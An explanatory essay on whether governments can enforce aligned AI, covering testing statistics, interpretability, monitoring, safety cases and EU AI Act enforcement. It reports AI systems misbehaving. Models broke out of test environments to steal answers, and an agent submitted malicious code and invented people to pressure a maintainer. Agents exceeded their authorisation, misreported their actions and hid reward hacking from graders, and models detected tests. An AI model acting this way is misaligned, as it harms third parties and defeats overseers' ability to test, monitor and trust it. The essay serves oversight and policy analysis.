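# Whether governments can enforce the use of aligned AI, and what enforcement would require

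## What would a rule requiring aligned AI have to do?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend and respect the limits they set, even when nobody is observing it. Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much of this work to do. Proposals to have governments decide go back at least to 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license advanced AI. Senators of both parties proposed similar regulators, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). In September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI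 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

To enforce the use of aligned AI, a government would have to make all developers and users, including unwilling ones, deploy only systems that fit the definition above. How hard that is depends on what the rule requires, whom it applies to, and when it applies.

### Alignment, misuse and accuracy

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent, a system that can use software tools and carry out a series of steps by itself, to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. If the agent mistakes two customers for one and deletes a record, it has pursued the right goal but made an error of accuracy. If an employee tells the agent to copy out the customers' card numbers so that he can sell them, that is misuse, meaning harm that a person does with an AI system. It is misalignment if the agent, asked only to remove duplicates, finds an administrator's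 password, uses it to finish faster, and then reports that it stayed within its permissions. Nobody told it to do that, and being better at telling customers apart would not have prevented it.

In practice, the same ability can raise both dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model named Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such ability would be dangerous whether a criminal directed the model or it went astray by itself. Developers still test for the two dangers separately. OpenAI's safety overview for the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff may use it and, separately, training against jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to do what it should refuse.

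Alignment does not by itself prevent misuse. A system that does what its user wants is more useful to a thief, unless its limits include refusing to help with theft. A government that ensured AI systems obeyed their users perfectly would still need criminal law to deal with people who use AI to commit crimes.

### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights, first so that the model predicts text well and later, through reinforcement learning, so that it produces more of the behaviour that earns a reward. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it by training it further. Once a model works, the developer's staff may use it to write code or run experiments. This internal deployment can begin long before the public hears of the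 model. At release, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Businesses then build the model into products, connect it to their files and decide what it may access or change.

A rule requiring aligned AI would need to cover models before release as well as at release. Release is an obvious point to regulate because it happens in public and, for an open-weight model, is the last moment at which the developer has any control. But a rule on release alone would have done nothing about a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. The company then stopped training new models for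 two weeks, added monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments more tightly.

OpenAI now sets different safeguards for each stage of a model's development and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. An earlier policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards sooner for more dangerous models. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. A legislature could set its requirements at the same stages. A rule that applies earlier can prevent more harm but gives an inspector less to examine, since the model may still change a good deal before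 training ends.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax", which markovial's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of making a system aligned compared with building an unaligned one. It consists of developers' hours, computing power, delay and lost performance. If the tax were zero, developers would have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system removed all of its performance, a law requiring aligned AI would amount to a ban on AI. Enforcement matters between these extremes, where alignment is possible but some developers would gain by leaving it out.

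According to markovial's summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes finding the will to pay the alignment tax from doing research that lowers it. A state can support the research with grants, but the case for involving a state is stronger when it comes to paying the tax, because a company's willingness to pay depends on what its rivals do.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two developers compete, and each chooses whether to align its system or skip the work. The table gives one developer's profit.

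| | Rival aligns | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer aligns | 90 | 60 |
| Developer skips | 130 | 100 |

If both companies align their systems, each earns 90. If neither does, each earns 100, while the public bears the harm their systems cause. If only one skips alignment, it reaches the market sooner with a cheaper product and earns 130, while the other earns 60. Skipping alignment therefore earns a company 40 more whether its rival aligns (130 instead of 90) or not (100 instead of 60). Aligning becomes more profitable once the expected penalty for skipping, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds 40. At 41, a company that skips can expect 89 if its rival aligns and 59 otherwise, which is 1 less than it would earn by aligning.

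The two developers together earn 200 when both skip alignment and 180 when both align, so neither has a reason to ask for a rule, even though society is worse off once the harm to the public exceeds 20. This differs from the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back. The developers would face that dilemma if each had to bear 20 of the harm from its own skipping, through lawsuits or lost trust. Each would then earn 80 if both skipped and 90 if both aligned, but each would still earn more by skipping, whatever the other did (110 rather than 90 if the other aligned, 80 rather than 60 if the other skipped). Companies in that position would welcome a rule that also bound their rivals.

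OpenAI has lately argued as if it were in that position. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company holds that a lab that slows down alone can lose ground, and that its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt it competitively. Days before OpenAI announced a pause in some model work in August, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, so this was not clearly a case of one company skipping precautions. If a rival does release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements after confirming that the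 risk has really changed and saying so publicly.

### When the market rewards alignment

The table assumes that customers do not care. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued in early 2025 that they do, or soon will. Its essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, compares alignment to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30. The essay's best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Researchers developed the method to make models less harmful, and the leading companies adopted it because it made the product better.

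Suppose customers paid enough for reliability that an aligned developer facing a careless rival earned 110, and a careless developer facing an aligned rival earned 80. Each developer would then earn more by aligning, whatever its rival did, so no inspector would be needed.

Some of this has surely happened already. But buyers reward what they can see, and they may never notice that an agent has concealed what it did. Harm can also fall on a third party instead of the customer, as it did on Hugging Face. AE Studio concedes that methods like those it lists are highly unlikely to be enough for systems far more capable than people. One of its ten examples of alignment as an advantage is a technique for reducing the alignment tax, which suggests that the tax exists.

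Better evidence for the optimists came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The new model was better at finishing hard tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead. At times it tried to use outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun. These are failures of alignment in the strict sense. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) says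 the concern goes beyond wrong answers to whether the agent kept to its task and reliably reported what it did.

So OpenAI did accept the tax by delaying its model, and according to the published accounts, no regulator told it to. But it was under pressure. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and after a summer of incidents involving runaway agents. The delay was also bearable because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale that same month. Zeff called the decision a rare case. OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result. It could have decided not to delay without breaking any rule on alignment, and a law would be meant for companies that make that choice.

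### Five conditions

A rule requiring aligned AI needs the same five things as a speed limit: a standard that someone can test, a way to detect breaches, an identifiable person or company to hold responsible, a penalty large enough to deter breaches, and authority over everyone whose compliance matters. A speed limit works because a device can measure 50 kilometres an hour, police and cameras catch some of the drivers who go faster, a number plate connects the car to an owner, the fine deters speeding, and the limit binds everyone on the road.

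"Aligned" is closer to "drive safely" than to a speed limit of 50, so a rule that required it without defining it further would invite a dispute over every violation. Stanford HAI warned that how to put high-level terms such as "dangerous capabilities" into practice is not self-evident, and that doing so is in some cases not technically feasible. OpenAI set its own pass mark for whether a model stayed within its authorisation, and another developer could set a lower one and sincerely report that its model had passed. An outside examiner would also have to account for the ability of some models to distinguish a test from real use.

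A speed limit without cameras or patrols is only advice, and drivers who know where a camera is slow down for it and then speed up again. AI developers can see their own systems far better than any agency could, yet OpenAI still took a week to find out about the Hugging Face incident. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports could not have known sooner.

Detecting a violation doesn't help if nobody can be identified as responsible, as when a traffic camera photographs a car with false plates. One company may train a model, a second may alter it, and a third may connect it to a payment system, and after an accident each can blame the other two. The law can settle that by naming the responsible party in advance, much as some countries hold a car's registered owner liable for a parking fine. That doesn't work against an unknown person who downloaded the weights and changed them at home.

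A courier who earns 40 euros by arriving early will not slow down to avoid a fine of 20. A penalty would likewise have to exceed 40 to deter the developers in the table, although nobody knows the figure so exactly for a real company.

A rule is most likely to backfire if it lacks reach. If a speed limit binds only locally registered cars, the others overtake them. In the table, both developers skip and earn 100 each when there is no rule. If a government can bind only one of them, that developer's earnings fall to 60, its rival's rise to 130, and the rival's system still harms the public. The rival may be out of reach because it is in another country, publishes its weights anonymously, or is part of the state. Governments exempt ambulances and police cars from speed limits for good reasons, and they would find reasons to exempt their armed forces and intelligence services, which may run some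 of the most powerful systems.

### Requiring a result, a process or a ban

The rule as described so far demands a result, namely an aligned system. A legislature could instead require a careful process, as it does with driving tests and regular brake inspections. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Existing law already leans towards requiring a process. OpenAI has published a governance framework to show how its practices for assessing and reducing risk match California's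 Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

An inspector with ordinary skills can check whether a company followed a process of running tests, writing them up and acting on them. But a company can complete every step and still release a misaligned model without breaking any rule. Stanford HAI called this kind of gap a regulatory mismatch, in which a regime fails to remedy the risk it was meant to address, and found that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could all suffer from it. It was more hopeful about the reporting of harmful incidents and third-party audits under official oversight, both of which would give the government useful information.

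A ban forbids a whole class of systems, whether or not a particular one is aligned. It is easy to apply if the boundary is measurable, but it gives up whatever good the forbidden systems might have done and does nothing about misaligned systems below that boundary. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their ban would be conditional, with developers required to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. They left open where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass it. A safety case has the same gap, because its argument can be no better than the tests behind it. A government that chose either form would therefore still need a way to find out how a model behaves.

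## Can a regulator tell whether an AI system is aligned?

In a typical alignment evaluation, a tester gives the model a job, some tools and a limit to respect, then counts how often it oversteps the limit. This measures the failure rate under test conditions, but a regulator needs to know the failure rate in real use. Estimating one from the other requires assumptions that are harder to defend for newer models.

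### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^3000, which is very close to e^(−3000p). This chance falls as p rises, and statisticians usually rule out values of p that put it below 5%. Setting e^(−3000p) equal to 0.05 gives 3000p ≈ 3, so the upper bound on p is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

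A popular model may take ten million actions a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean results in a row. Whether that matters depends on the kind of failure, since 10,000 break-ins would do far more harm than 10,000 badly formatted spreadsheets.

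The tests are also rarely independent. An evaluator may write 100 scenarios and run each 30 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 3,000 results provide no more information than 100 would, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%.

The problem is worse if the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in all of them. Only the other 30 tests provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. If there are no failures in those 30, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%, or up to a million failures a day. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper bound, however many tests the evaluator runs.

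### Provoking a failure

Evaluators can try to provoke rare failures instead of waiting for them. They can give a model very hard or impossible tasks, leave a forbidden shortcut available, or turn off the filters normally used with it. This finds faults with far fewer tests, but it doesn't show how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, unintentionally provoked a serious failure. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which seven models had to find protected data on a simulated network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times in total. They deliberately left the internet connected and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had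 nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This is not the failure rate of a product on sale, because the public could not buy the model in that configuration, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some of the agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Given these results, a developer could not have kept claiming that this model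 reliably respected its limits.

The institute then studied why it had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. Long tasks exceed a model's working memory, so the model relies on a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or paused the run to ask it about the maintainer.

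After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, although for some of them this gap between answers and behavior depended on how the researchers worded the question. A regulator that examined Mythos 5 by interviewing it would have learned that it could state the rule, but not whether it would follow it.

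### When the model recognises the test

The same researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether July's behaviour was a one-off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not trying in the other runs.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for holding back |
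|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. In the replays of the July incident, where the attack was already under way, GPT-5.5 did go ahead with it. Opus 5.5 held back in those replays too, and mostly wrote that attacking was outside its task.

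Opus 5.5's result may reflect better alignment, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the fall from 60% to zero came from that and how much from better detection of tests. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Researchers call this ability to detect tests evaluation awareness. It makes the calculation with 30 useful results out of 3,000 a practical problem, because the tester doesn't know which 30 are useful. The main clue is the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI researchers, who use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading and oversight, warn that a model may stop writing such reasoning legibly as training goes on.

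A model can also look worse than it is if it believes a situation is staged. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. An attack on someone it believed was fictional is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. However, in July Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, on poor grounds. For example, it often inferred that a project's maintainer was also an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The institute's researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real. That seems right, because a system that attacks people whenever it convinces itself they are imaginary isn't safe to deploy.

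Two tests of roughly the same thing can also disagree. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in the British scenarios, Sol attempted an attack in 7% of runs and Astra in 32%. Both results could be right, because the scenarios differ and Astra's suspicions make the British figure harder to interpret. But if a law merely required developers to test whether their models exceed their authorisation, OpenAI could satisfy it with its own test, which Astra never failed. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

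### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour can mislead, an inspector would want to examine what produces it. As a model runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to translate these into concepts people understand, such as "this is a test" or "the user will not notice".

The best-known test of whether inspectors can find a hidden goal is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted one in a model. The goal was to score well with the reward model, a second program that often does the grading during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks, and it went on to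 exploit others without being trained to. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of scoring well rather than a set of separate habits. They also trained it not to admit to this aim when asked.

Four teams had three days to look for the objective, without knowing what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They combined searches of the training data, unusual prompts, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more recognisable pieces. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

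This result is encouraging for auditors with deep access and discouraging for those without it, though four teams are a small sample. The task was also easier than a real audit in two ways. First, the teams had good reason to think there was something to find, whereas a real auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the problem is well hidden. Second, the researchers had installed the objective using documents that described it, so a search of the training data could find them. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents.

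Some leading researchers no longer aim to fully understand a model in the near future. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how networks work, towards research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. To investigate incidents and help monitor its models, Anthropic now uses tools that turn the models' internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A regulator could ask for the output of these tools as supporting evidence, particularly after an accident, but no existing method would let it read off a model's goals and compare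 them with the ones the developer intended.

### Watching the model at work

Monitoring avoids part of the testing problem because it records what the model does in real jobs, so it can catch faults that no tester thought of. But it catches them only after the model has acted, or at best as it acts, and it misses faults the monitor doesn't recognise.

Even finding the right records is hard. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had got into outside systems during hacking evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident,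 from January. Anthropic found this set only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. The second search is decent evidence that there was no fifth case. But Anthropic was searching its own records and had every reason to be thorough, and a serious incident had still gone unnoticed for about seven months.

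Much monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The British researchers say they could not have understood the July incident without it. But training can make the chain of thought less reliable for monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which the model's written reasoning was accidentally exposed to the grading process. During training, words associated with reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the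 reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

An inspector who counted suspicious words in that first run would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more. The model had received more reward when it left certain things out, so it learned to conceal them, though Google had not intended to teach it this.

The written reasoning may become less informative even if no developer makes this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's reasoning can also be misleading even when it is written out in full. In an incident at Anthropic similar to the British one, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because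 the model's stated reasons, though invalid, made its actions look acceptable.

An outside examiner may not get to see a model's reasoning. For the UK institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

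Since each method has gaps, a developer can combine several of them in a safety case. Anthropic (2025) published an early example, which assesses the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would lead to catastrophe, along with reviews by an internal team and by METR. The document was a pilot, as the company had concluded that Opus 4 was not yet capable enough for its policy to require one.

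A safety case of this kind might argue that the model shows no inclination to sabotage, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that its limited permissions would contain the damage if the monitors missed it. If each safeguard fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may also know how to word its reasoning so that a monitor lets it pass. If whatever defeats the tests usually defeats the monitor and the permissions too, the true risk is close to 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on whether the safeguards could fail for a common reason, but there are no good data on that for frontier models.

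A developer can sometimes argue instead that its model cannot evade oversight, whatever its motives. This argument is stronger while it is true, because capability is easier to test than motive. The developer has to make it again for each new model, though, and at some point it will stop being true.

### Why laws settle for proxies

If nobody can measure alignment directly, a legislature has to regulate something it hopes accompanies alignment. That is why California's and the European Union's rules emphasize process, requiring companies to document tests, write plans for managing risk and report serious incidents. The amount of computing power used to train a model is also a proxy, but for its capability rather than its behavior. The process requirements are easy to check, and a company that has to write down how its model could fail may notice something it would otherwise have missed.

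People begin to work towards a proxy once they are judged by it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Google's training run is a small example, with a model in the place of the regulated company. A developer that must pass a published test can train its model on similar problems until it passes, and the test then measures how well the model has learned the test. If incident reports bring bad publicity or fines, the easiest way to have fewer of them is to look less hard for incidents. AISI and Anthropic both had incidents to report in 2026 because they went through their transcripts, and a laboratory that deleted its logs every week would have had fewer to report. Risk plans also tend to change over time, until lawyers write them mainly so that nobody can show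 that the company broke them.

Regulators can slow the drift by keeping some tests secret, replacing them often, and penalising concealing an incident far more heavily than having one. They can also ask whether a test was written before or after training, which OpenAI made clearer in its September revision of the Astra card. These measures make the gap between the proxy and alignment harder to exploit, but they don't remove it.

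Those who favour regulation reply that no safety regulator has ever had proof that a product is safe. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that strikes one in several thousand, as the rule of three implies. Regulators approve drugs on such evidence and keep monitoring them once they are on sale. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is less than one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long, so officials rely on analysis, component tests and backup systems. They sometimes get it wrong, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, but few people concluded that governments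 should stop certifying aircraft.

This is a good reason to think a requirement can be worthwhile even if the regulator can't verify it perfectly. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because a pill has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, and a wing doesn't bend less when an engineer is measuring it. A closer parallel is Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the exhaust cleaner until the test was over. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so there was somebody to prosecute, but training can produce similar behavior in an AI model without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

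Regulators in aviation and medicine also learn slowly, from products that stay the same for years. OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with a new model a month after putting it on sale, which leaves regulators little time to learn from experience and correct a mistaken approval. Withdrawing a bad model also works only while the developer controls it, and developers don't control open-weight models once they release them.

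### What an inspector could establish today

It is much easier to show that a model is misaligned than that it is aligned. One well-documented attack on a stranger refutes the claim that a model reliably keeps to its limits, but no number of test runs without a violation can prove that claim. A regulator could therefore already enforce a rule of the form "do not release a model that does this in that test", if it chose the test itself and kept the details from the developer.

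A regulator could also check many claims about the developer. With access to the company's records, an inspector can find out whether staff ran the tests they reported, whether they ran them on the version that went on sale, and whether they reported incidents on time. An inspector can also measure how much of an agent's work is reviewed, by people or by software, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such a figure. Checking whether an agent can reach the open internet from a test environment is ordinary computer security work. After July, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An inspector can check whether an environment meets that standard without knowing anything about the model's goals.

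No regulator could confirm today that a frontier model has no hidden objective, that its written reasoning leaves out nothing important, or that it acts the same way when it believes it is unobserved. Testing could show that a model fails less than once in ten million actions only if somebody ran tens of millions of tests that the model could not distinguish from real work. If a statute made any of these a condition of release, the regulator would have to reject every frontier model or take the developer's word.

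## What can governments already compel, and what happened when they tried?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to look for serious risks, reduce them and keep records, but it does not require them to prove that their models are aligned. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. The United States has no comparable federal law, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department got two of the world's most advanced models switched off everywhere by sending one letter. California began requiring safety plans and incident reports in January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027.

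### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic" risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control comes closest to misalignment. A provider of one of these models would break the law if it never checked whether the model might evade supervision, but it might comply even if the model turned out to be misaligned, as long as it had checked carefully and taken sensible precautions.

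These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, could only ask for cooperation. It can now require it, using powers that *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as designed to escalate.

Enforcement would normally begin with a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the demand, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers can reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out.

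If the answers aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how far that access can go. It can include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Evaluators can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access.

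In an experiment, Anthropic planted an objective in a model, and only the teams with deep access found it. The Commission's experts could start with that kind of access. They can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record their tests, which keeps the test questions out of the developer's next round of training.

*Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for this harsher measure. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

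Under Article 101, a developer that refuses any of this risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaking the rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers, ignoring a corrective measure and denying access to a model. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. Those figures appear in Article 99, which deals with misleading answers to national authorities.

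The difference matters because a company with something to hide will compare the penalty for withholding information with the penalty for what its documents reveal. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces up to €600 million for a violation and up to €600 million for hiding one. If the maximum fine for withholding information were 1% of turnover, the company would risk only €200 million by refusing to answer, so refusing might be cheaper.

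Fining a company takes time because the Commission must first show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if an infringement is apparent at first sight and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest.

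### The first European cases

The new powers arrived just after an incident they seemed well suited to address. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), they did it to steal the hidden answers to their test. This was misalignment rather than misuse, since nobody had asked the models to attack another company. The incident also embarrassed the regulator. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office got a second case when Anthropic discovered that Claude had got into outside systems during the company's own tests.

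The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about how they manage that risk. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

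OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office decided these were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about the summer's incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin. The Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether any victims were in the EU. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Stanciuc cites in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Officially, the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

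This is a normal pace for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, it opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. If a case against OpenAI opened now and took as long, it would end in late 2028. OpenAI was selling a successor to Sol within about two months of the Hugging Face incident. A decision in 2028 could still punish the company and change how it runs its tests, but it would come too late to affect how the models involved are used.

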